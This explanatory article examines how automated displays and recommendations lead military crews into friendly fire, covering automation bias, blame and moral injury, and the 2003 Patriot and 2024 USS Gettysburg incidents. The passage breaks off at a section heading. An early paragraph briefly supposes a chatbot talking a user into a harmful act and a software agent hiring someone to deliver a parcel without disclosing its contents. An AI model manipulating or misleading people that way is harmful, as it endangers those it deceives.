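# Human crews directed by machines to harm others: how it happens and who answers for it

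## How a machine can direct a crew to do harm

The people who operate missile batteries, warships, aircraft and targeting cells rarely see what they shoot at. They work from displays where software has already sorted radar returns, signals or database entries into categories, and many of these systems also recommend what to do next. When the sorting is wrong, the crew may kill civilians or people on its own side. Machine direction means any way a machine steers a person's action, whether through the picture it shows, a recommendation, an order, persuasion or payment. A crew is the people who operate such a system together, and an operator is the person who carries out or approves the action, whatever their rank. Disputes about such deaths are mostly over how much of the decision was still the operator's and who should answer for the rest.

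In wartime, an air-defence battery's radar may pick up a fast object descending towards the battery. The computer compares the object's speed, height and path with stored profiles, and the console displays the symbol for an incoming missile. The crew sends an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer to identify themselves, but gets no reply. Neither a missile nor an allied jet with a faulty transponder would answer. The crew has seconds to decide whether to fire. If it fires and the object is an allied jet, it commits friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. If it holds fire and the object is a missile, the crew and the troops behind it may die.

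This scene does not require advanced AI. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists several weapons that have for decades been able to select and engage targets, under defined conditions, without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. They include Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system; Aegis, the US Navy's combat system; and Phalanx, a close-range weapon. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says that a Patriot battery's radar feeds a control station that manages the launches, and that the manufacturer, Raytheon, has described the system as automated with a human override. If a crew can only stop a launch, doing nothing for ten seconds is in effect agreeing to it.

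How far a crew should trust a missile symbol depends partly on what share of the objects in the sector are missiles, which the console does not show. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 objects cross the sector, of which 10 are missiles and 990 are aircraft. The software recognises every missile and mislabels only 2 per cent of the aircraft. It will then put the missile symbol on 10 missiles and about 20 aircraft, so about two symbols in three are wrong, even though the software classifies 98 per cent of all objects correctly. A crew that knows only the 98 per cent figure has good reason to fire. The same symbol would be far more reliable during a heavy missile attack with few aircraft about. No crew can work this out in seconds, so someone has to do it beforehand and tell them.

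### Four forms of machine direction

A console can lead a crew to shoot without anyone ordering it. The display omits or misstates a fact that would change their decision, so only the wrong action looks sensible, even to a competent person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how instruments misled operators in this way in 1979 at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought too much water was flowing and shut off pumps that the reactor needed. The paper also describes a worse case, Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. The aircraft had stalled with its nose so high that the computer rejected the sensor reading and stopped the stall warning.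 Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning sounded again.

A machine can also direct people through a recommendation that becomes the default. In a decision-support system, software ranks, classifies or recommends, and a person formally decides. Such systems fall in the middle of a ten-step scale of automation that Elish takes from earlier engineering research. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. People exercise less judgment over a recommendation when accepting it takes one keystroke and the prompts come all day. The Military Times opinion piece *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) gives the example of a radiation therapy machine that kept halting with unexplained error messages. Its operators got used to pressing P to proceed, dozens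 or hundreds of times a day, and one of them restarted it several times without knowing that each restart delivered another overdose.

A crew may also obey a machine's order because rules or sanctions back it. When an airliner's collision-avoidance computer issues an instruction to climb, aviation rules require the pilots to climb, even if an air traffic controller has told them to descend. The computer's authority comes entirely from the regulators and the airline, who can punish a pilot who disobeys.

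A machine can direct people through persuasion or payment, without a console or a chain of command. A chatbot can talk a user into a harmful act, or a software agent can hire a stranger to deliver a parcel without telling him what is inside. The person who acts may not know that he is dealing with a machine.

Real systems mix these forms. One console may show a misleading symbol and recommend a launch, in a unit whose rules penalise hesitation. Separating the forms is still useful because each traces back to a different human decision: how to design the display, what to make the default, which rule to write, or whether to release the software agent at all. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that these earlier decisions matter more than military inquiries tend to acknowledge. It examines four cases, including the 1988 shootdown of an Iran Air airliner by the US warship *Vincennes*, and finds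 that in each, senior procurement officials' and contractors' choices about software development were central to how software added to the risk of an accident. It does not deny that the crews made errors.

### What "compelled" can mean

Crews directed by machines are rarely compelled in the ordinary sense, by force or the threat of it. *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by the philosopher Matthias, sets out three conditions for holding anyone responsible: the person must know the particular facts surrounding the action, be able to form a decision freely, and have suitable alternatives to choose from. These conditions are a better starting point than the ordinary idea of compulsion, because all three can fail without a threat from anyone.

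Lack of time is the most obvious cause, and it most often occurs alongside a lack of other information. A crew that can see the sky only through the console cannot check whether the console is right. Training matters as much. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for 35 years, wrote that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. Breaking Defense quotes him in its account of the allied aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003. A crew that has learned to trust the system, and has never practised doubting it, loses the ability to use its override switch.

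An operator who fears blame may follow a machine's recommendation despite real doubts. If the recommendation turns out to be wrong, the operator has done what the system and the procedure advised, whereas an operator who wrongly overrides it has acted alone. From the outside, following the recommendation looks like free consent.

Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction. The concept grew out of research on cockpits in the 1990s, especially by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka.

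Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. They sat at a computer, kept a marker on a moving target, watched gauges and reported when a symbol passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the other instruments. Students followed the recommendation 3.92 times on average, and only one student never did.

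Students who had the aid estimated that it gave correct instructions about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. Although they underrated it, they still obeyed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. A warning that the system makes mistakes, which many manuals offer, is therefore weak protection. Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and students without it to about 84, so an organisation that looks only at the average has good reason to install such an aid.

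Students at a desk work in very different conditions from soldiers under fire. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, provides the closest link between the two. It found complacency towards automation in experts as well as novices, especially when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. People can also be biased against automation, and Kahn and colleagues include a case involving Aegis in which that bias caused the harm.

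Time pressure is not essential either. Kahn and colleagues also recount how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches. Nobody there had to decide within seconds, but the institution still preferred to believe that hundreds of its branch managers were thieves rather than that the system was wrong.

Operators' sense of control can differ from the control they actually have. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, review evidence that people who perceive more agency in an AI system tend to feel less agency themselves, even when their actual control has not changed, and tend to shift responsibility to the system. An operator who says "I had no choice" may therefore be sincere but mistaken. Investigators need the logs, procedures and training records to determine whether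 the operator had a choice.

Compulsion is therefore a matter of degree. A crew that ignored a second source of information was less compelled than a crew that had none. But automation bias can lead a crew to ignore that source. If most people in the same position would have made the same mistake, the designers could have foreseen it and share responsibility for the failure to check.

Meaningful human control requires that a person have enough information, time and power to decide on a use of force, not just formally approve it. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and its meaning remains unsettled. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) summarises a study in which van Diggelen and colleagues asked experts in military operations, philosophy and engineering what such control involves. The experts agreed that systems and operators need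 moral sensitivity, but disagreed about how much initiative a system may take.

### Blame, and what it does to the operator

After an accident, people often blame the last person to touch the controls. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its reputation at the expense of the nearest human. Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the press blamed the computer for overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Elish suggests this was partly because the faults came to light slowly, after months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer.

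Philosophers have worried about responsibility gaps, which are harms for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility. Matthias introduced the idea for machines that keep learning in use, since neither the maker nor the operator can then predict what the machine will do. Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine can satisfactorily be held responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise count as a war crime. He thinks requiring a human to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a while, but armies would be pushed to drop the requirement as battles became faster.

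Criminal law has older doctrines for harm done at another's direction. A defendant who pleads superior orders claims to have acted on the command of a government or superior. Under command responsibility, a commander is liable for subordinates' crimes that he or she should have prevented or punished. Both doctrines presuppose a human superior. A symbol on a screen is not one, although a human superior may have told the crew to rely on it.

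Whatever a court or inquiry decides, the operator may suffer moral injury from the act. Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate one's own moral beliefs, or from betrayal by those in authority. This definition combines two accounts. Shay (2014), a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans, describes it in *Moral Injury* as a betrayal of what is right, by someone who holds legitimate authority, when the stakes are high. Litz, Stein and colleagues (2009), in *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans*, focus on what service members themselves do, fail to prevent or witness. Griffin and colleagues (2019), in their research review *Moral Injury*, note that the field has no agreed definition. A crew that shoots down an ally because its system showed a false symbol could fit both accounts, since its members did the killing and may also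 feel let down by those who gave them the system. Shay says that the two kinds can coexist and that either can lead to the other.

### The available evidence and how to question it

There is no known documented case of an AI system, acting alone, forcing one crew to attack another. Armed forces disclose little about their targeting software, so the lack of a public case is weaker evidence than it would be in civil aviation. In the incidents on record, people bought the system, wrote the rules for its use and sent the crew in. In most of them, someone kept at least a formal power to refuse.

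These incidents still show that software far simpler than current AI, with no aims of its own, has been enough to turn a trained crew against the wrong target. A more capable system could direct people by the same means. The incidents cannot show how often such a system would make mistakes, or what would happen if it pursued a goal its owners had not set.

To judge how much of the direction in a given case came from the machine, investigators first use whatever records survive to establish what it displayed, recommended or ordered, because witnesses tend to remember a recommendation as firmer or vaguer than it was. They then ask what the crew could know at that moment, which is less than investigators know a year later. Finally, they ask whether the crew could refuse. Even with an override, that depends on how many seconds the crew had, whether anyone had practised using it, and what happened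 to people who used it.

Lo Bue and colleagues report an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which wording changed whom readers held responsible for a harm. Both versions described the same kind of harm, but one said that "Dr. AI" had advised it and the other said that people had used an AI system to advise on it. The wording had the most effect on readers with little experience of such systems.

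## Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two losses, a US Air Force F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot radar that was tracking it. The batteries were there mainly to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted up to 40 American fire units and 22 from four allied countries. It noted that the units had no assigned role against aircraft. They could still fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so practically any aircraft on a Patriot screen belonged to the coalition.

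### From radar return to launch

The main parts of a Patriot battery are launchers, a radar and a crewed control station, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). The radar tracks objects in the sky, and the computer uses each one's altitude, speed and trajectory to classify it as a friendly aircraft, a hostile aircraft or a particular type of missile. It also predicts where a missile will land. The crew sees the result as an icon on a screen. A Raytheon vice-president told the Los Angeles Times that in heavy fighting two operators watch identical displays and confirm targets together. The second operator may catch a mistake by the first, but has no separate information that would reveal an error by the computer.

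In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort the interceptor in flight. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) criticises the automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, because it gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement once it has begun.

Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the US Army deployed briefly in the 1970s to defend against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews had to engage ballistic missiles too quickly for a person to take part in each step. Hawley says the Army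 became complacent about the automatic mode after that war, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) should protect a friendly aircraft whether the battery is in automatic or semi-automatic mode. In Iraq, coalition aircraft used two IFF modes, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. A valid answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer is weak evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be faulty or the battery may lack the right codes.

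### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. It was still 22 March in Britain, which is why accounts differ on the date. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the RAF board of inquiry's findings. The pilot had just started his descent, at about 17,900 feet. The Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They got no answer to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. With about one minute to decide whether to engage, they launched. The interceptor killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams, instantly. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from the computer's classification to the aircraft's destruction at three minutes.

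The classification software worked as specified. Its designers had written the criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending to land also met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the characteristics the computer used to identify a hostile missile. When the crew queried the aircraft and got no reply, they were repeating a test that had already contributed to the classification, so what felt like a second check could not reveal a faulty transponder.

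The crew lacked other checks too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They also had no Mode 1 codes, perhaps because of these poor connections. Unlike the students in Skitka's experiment, who followed bad recommendations with accurate gauges in front of them, the crew had little information to check the system against. When the board described the battery as operating "autonomously", it meant that the battery was separated from its battalion, not that the computer had taken over. It thought that a better view of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. The Cove notes that the other Tornado's IFF was working.

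The crew could still have waited, and the board found that the computer would then probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. But they could not have known this, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the symbol had been right and they had waited, they could have lost their radar and perhaps their lives.

The Tornado's crew did not know of the danger either. Ground crew had checked its Mode 4 transponder before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any query during the mission. It suspected a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but the crew had no reason to use them because they thought theirs was working.

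The American and British accounts differ in emphasis. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, five of them concerning the Patriot and its use. The British account is more convincing because transponder failures are ordinary, and the rest of the system should have been able to withstand one. In an MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) argues generally for examining how parts interact instead of stopping at a failed component or an operator to blame.

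The machine supplied the false identification, but people had chosen the criteria, the training and the rules that allowed the crew to fire on the basis of it. The Ministry's summary attributes the launch to the crew but does not specify the battery's operating mode, so it is unclear whether the crew had to approve the shot or whether the battery would fire unless they stopped it.

### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to the CENTCOM statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. A US official explained that the radar was some distance from the main battery, Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) reported.

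In this incident it was the pilot who acted on a machine's indication. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot probably knew a missile system's radar was tracking him but may have thought it was Iraqi. The Defense Science Board also described the target as a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". An accurate warning can still mislead a pilot if it shows that a radar has locked on to him but not whose radar it is. No known public account describes exactly what this pilot's cockpit displayed or how much time he had.

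By then, many allied pilots considered the Patriots a greater threat than Iraq's own missiles, according to the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who is quoted in a Trench Art article on the F-16 incident. Some had to manoeuvre violently and radio the AWACS, the coalition's airborne radar planes, to make a Patriot break its lock. The Air Force maintained that the F-16 pilot did not know he was firing at Americans. Another F-16 pilot said he was glad nobody was hurt, but that there was now one fewer radar to target them.

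It is also unclear what the Patriot crew was doing. The Los Angeles Times reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing. According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If that unconfirmed account is right, nobody was at the console to notice that the radar was tracking an American jet.

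### The F/A-18

In his last e-mail home, Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, wrote that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his top concerns, UPI (2003) reported. On 2 April he and another pilot were flying back to their aircraft carrier, the *Kitty Hawk*, when Patriot missiles hit his F/A-18 near Karbala.

CENTCOM released a summary of its investigation 20 months later, and The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence of events. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected the same apparent missile and concluded that it and the unit it was protecting were the target. Each report made the other crews more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of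 two missiles. The published summary did not explain why everyone had made the same mistake, and the Post's account of it gives no decision time.

Hawley gives a different account of how White's jet was shot down. After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, which let the batteries stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but he either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The newer PAC-3 type of Patriot interceptor switches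 to its own seeker near its expected target. With no missile there, the seeker locked on to White's jet.

A 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, cited by Brookings, gives a third version, in which the Patriot recommended firing and an operator approved without independently examining the information available to him.

In all three versions, the system reported a missile that wasn't there, but the versions differ on whether anyone decided to shoot. If the command centre ordered a launch, or an operator approved one, then a person accepted the false report and acted on it. If Hawley is right, the tactical director did not intend his order to cause a launch, and a precaution against automatic firing ended up triggering it. Hawley led the Army Research Laboratory's later work on the crews. His account is plausible because it explains how a cautious order could produce a launch, which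 the other versions do not, but the public record doesn't establish which version is correct.

The agreement between the two batteries was probably weaker evidence than it seemed to the people involved. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's radar signals and generated false targets, which their computers then matched to real aircraft nearby. This is a hypothesis, though it fits Hawley's mention of interference. If the same interference caused both tracks, the second battery's report did not confirm the first.

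There were also warnings that Patriot displays could show missiles that weren't there. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter Robert Riggs accompanied a battery during the war, gathered evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. The Register (2004) quotes an embedded reporter's account of a Raytheon technician bursting into a Patriot command post and shouting, "Don't shoot!"

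### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls behind the incidents, but cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. Second, Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis ships lacked the communication links and the means of matching one another's tracks that they needed to form a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. The Board thought this design was necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a war with nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition sorties.

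Those figures make it possible to work out what a missile symbol was worth. Assume that the software recognised all nine missiles and misread 1 friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile. This error rate is invented. The 41,000 sorties would then produce about 4 false alarms beside the 9 real ones, and about 4 of 13 alarms would be false. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, also invented, there would be 41 false alarms, and 41 of 50 would be false. In general,

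share of alarms that are false = *fN* / (*fN* + *M*),

where *f* is the rate at which the software misreads friendly sorties, *N* is the number of friendly sorties and *M* is the number of missiles. With the Board's figures, half of all alarms are false once *f* reaches 9 in 41,000, or about 1 in 4,600. A crew could work with such a system for months and never see it make a mistake.

The number of missiles matters just as much. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, only about 4 of 904 alarms would have been false at the hypothetical rate of 1 in 10,000, and it would have been reasonable to trust the symbol. The crews had trained for a war closer to that one than to the one they fought.

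The calculation is only an illustration. Many sorties never came near a battery, which would reduce the number of false alarms. Others passed several batteries, or the same one repeatedly, and the Board thought Patriots might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The calculation also treats all missiles alike. The Board's nine were ballistic missiles, and its summary mentions no Iraqi anti-radiation missile, so the anti-radiation missile symbol that led to the Tornado's loss may have been even less reliable. A day after that loss, an American jet hit a Patriot radar with an anti-radiation missile.

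Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of 11 engagements were mistakes. This ratio is a crude measure because it leaves out any false alarms that crews correctly ignored.

The nine successful engagements count in the system's favour. The Board judged eight of them certain and the ninth probable, and reported that none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life to the coalition. Postol, who had shown that the Army exaggerated the Patriot's success in 1991, said he would not accept the new claims without seeing the data. Holding fire can also kill people. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026) describes how an Iraqi jet hit the US frigate *Stark* with two missiles in 1987, killing 37 sailors. The frigate's crew had not activated its Phalanx gun and never fired a weapon. A commander who tells crews to doubt their displays accepts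 some risk of such deaths in return for fewer mistaken shots.

### What the crews had learned to do

The Army asked for Hawley's help in 2004, after Major General Michael Vane, who commanded its air-defence centre, sent an e-mail asking how to keep crews vigilant. Vane described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance. People are bad at watching a system that nearly always works, and when it fails they need time to understand the situation before they can act. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to notice that something was wrong, work out what was happening in the sky and overrule the computer.

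Training could have helped, but after 1991 the Army shortened it for operators and reduced the experience level of its crews. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. The RAF board reached a similar view of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had completed their training but had practised recognising generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, Shukla quotes a Patriot platoon leader who said that exercises packed in so much at once that they only taught crews to react. The Cove adds that routine Army postings moved people on before they had the years of practice the job requires.

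Hawley had warned of this in a 1992 paper on automation in air defence. He discussed it with the Army's system and training developers, without success. When he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, one of the investigators told him he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. This is Hawley's own recollection, and he has an obvious interest in having been right. Even so, the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and the Army had been told years earlier where such training could lead, so it is hard to call their behaviour unforeseeable.

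### Who was held to account

CENTCOM found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

After the F/A-18's loss, the Army's board of inquiry recommended a general officer's reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. It was apparently not followed, since CENTCOM announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, told the Post that he did not hold the young men responsible.

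White's widow, Akiko Ohata White, sued Raytheon in Massachusetts for negligence and breach of warranty, among other claims. She alleged that the Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft alarmingly often and that the company knew it. Raytheon first argued that the case raised a political question unsuitable for a court, but the judge rejected that argument in December 2007. In September 2008, the Secretary of the Army invoked the state secrets privilege over the Patriot's design, its vulnerabilities and the battery's rules of engagement.

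Raytheon responded to the allegations by arguing that the Army had known and accepted the system's limits, and that the operators could have prevented the accident by following procedure. It listed seven military failings, which Stearns (2008) sets out in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. Two concerned the crew at the consoles, where the tactical director had apparently not called up further data on the target and nobody had used the hold-fire order, which could have destroyed the interceptors in flight. Another was that White might not have switched on his transponder. The other four were decisions made higher up, including the failure to connect Patriot with the AWACS, which was correctly tracking White's jet as friendly. These were a defendant's arguments, although several rested on a letter from a senior Navy commander.

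Stearns dismissed the suit on 17 December 2008. He accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but saw no practical way for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without revealing state secrets. As a result, no jury weighed the company's share of the fault against the Army's, and the dismissal did not clear either of them. It also did not settle whether the law should hold makers, commanders or states liable in such cases, and the evidence needed to judge that question here stayed secret.

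### What the armed forces changed

The RAF's remedies addressed the transponder. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF exchange with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every type of IFF failure. Both would have given ZG710's crew a chance to discover the fault before they encountered a Patriot battery.

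The quickest change on the American side came after White's death, when the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. Hawley points out that getting permission often takes longer than a crew has to intercept a ballistic missile, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held authority over all Patriot shots.

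The Defense Science Board had called for more operator involvement, with new software, displays and training to support it. According to Brookings, a later Army manual allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce friendly fire. Crews may still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and usually do. The rule therefore works only if the computer classifies the target correctly. In 2003 it had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and White's jet as a ballistic missile, so the rule would not have protected either aircraft.

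Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system is not always right. Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question a classification. But he found that training was not substantially longer and that crews still did not stay in the job long enough to become proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script. The problem also extends to the Navy, whose cruiser USS *Gettysburg* attacked two of the Navy's own jets in 2024.

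## USS Gettysburg's attack on two US Navy jets, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were about to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet moments after its two crew members had ejected. The second narrowly missed the other jet. The cruiser's crew thought they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the area for about a year. *Gettysburg*'s displays labelled the jets only as "unknown", and the crew themselves decided they were missiles, whereas in 2003 the Patriot computers had labelled friendly jets as missiles.

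### How a cruiser identifies aircraft

A warship's captain directs its air defence from the combat information center, a room of consoles where the sailors on duty, called watchstanders, track what is in the sea and sky around the ship. On *Gettysburg* they used Aegis, which TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes as a centralised, automated system for command and weapons control. Aegis can fire on its own, but according to the Navy's investigators, the captain made the decision to fire that night.

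The ship's SPY-1 radar shows an object's position and speed, but not whose it is. An IFF query prompts the object to identify itself. Link 16, a radio network that connects ships and aircraft, adds the positions that friendly aircraft report for themselves and tracks from other units, such as the E-2D Hawkeye, the carrier's radar plane. Software then has to work out which radar return, IFF reply and network report belong to the same object. If they match, the display shows a friendly aircraft. If a reply is late or missing, or the reported position is slightly off, the radar return may stay unidentified on the screen.

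A contact marked "unknown" may therefore be an object that never identified itself, or one that did so while the ship's own equipment failed to show it. How much a missing reply should worry the crew depends on how well the equipment is working:

odds of a missile after no reply = odds before × P(no reply shown | missile) / P(no reply shown | friendly jet)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a watchstander thinks a contact is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet. A missile never replies to IFF. If the equipment shows replies from 98 per cent of friendly jets, a contact with no reply is 50 times as likely to be a missile as a jet. If faulty equipment shows only half of the replies, a missile is only twice as likely, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the contact is a friendly jet. A watchstander who does not know about the fault will still think a missile is 50 times as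 likely. One who also believes that every friendly jet has landed will be almost convinced that the contact is a missile before checking for a reply.

### The night of 21 December

The fullest published timeline, by Air Force Times, draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation report, which an admiral, Kavon Hakimzadeh, oversaw. The timeline uses Coordinated Universal Time (Zulu time in the military), so it dates the shots to late on 21 December, when it was already 22 December on the Red Sea.

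*Gettysburg* had reached the Red Sea on 18 December, four days after the carrier. At about 5 p.m. on the 21st, the strike group (the carrier and its escorts) launched its first attack on Houthi targets. Link 16 went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans had expected, and the strike group reassigned some of the attacking jets to defend the ships. *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him. He called his superiors to raise his concern.

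The jets began to return later that evening. A new team was then taking over in the combat information center, and its members did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, The Washington Times (2025) reported. *Gettysburg* was also recovering its own helicopter, which required it to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. The Hawkeye overhead also had radar trouble. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two jets still in the air appeared as unknown contacts, and the team mistook them for cruise missiles.

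The long Link 16 outage had ended more than two hours earlier, so it cannot by itself explain why the jets appeared as unknown. But investigators found that the network's performance was "noticeably degraded" in the hours before the shots, with repeated losses.

The first jet was serving as a tanker and had just refuelled the second. Its pilot and weapon systems officer saw the cruiser launch a missile and assumed it was meant for a drone they had been looking for. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected. The pilot's parachute had just opened when he heard the missile explode.

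About a minute later, the crew of the second jet saw another missile coming and lit their afterburners. They considered ejecting but were still aboard when the missile's motor burned out. It passed one or two plane lengths behind them, close enough to shake the jet, and they landed safely. The Washington Times reported that this missile "deactivated" before impact, which might mean somebody on the cruiser ended the engagement, but the aircrew described only a near miss. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third friendly aircraft without firing at it.

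At 11.25 p.m., the same minute as the first shot, the strike group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks" (friendly ones) on a contact previously identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, a duty officer, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Only an almost immediate order could have prevented the second launch, which came about a minute after the first, but the remaining delay left the third aircraft at risk. TWZ reports that other people called for a ceasefire, but the crew ignored or did not hear them.

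The blue tracks suggest that at least one display in the strike group correctly showed the jets as friendly when the cruiser fired. No public account establishes whether anyone in *Gettysburg*'s combat information center had the same information on screen.

### Faults in the equipment

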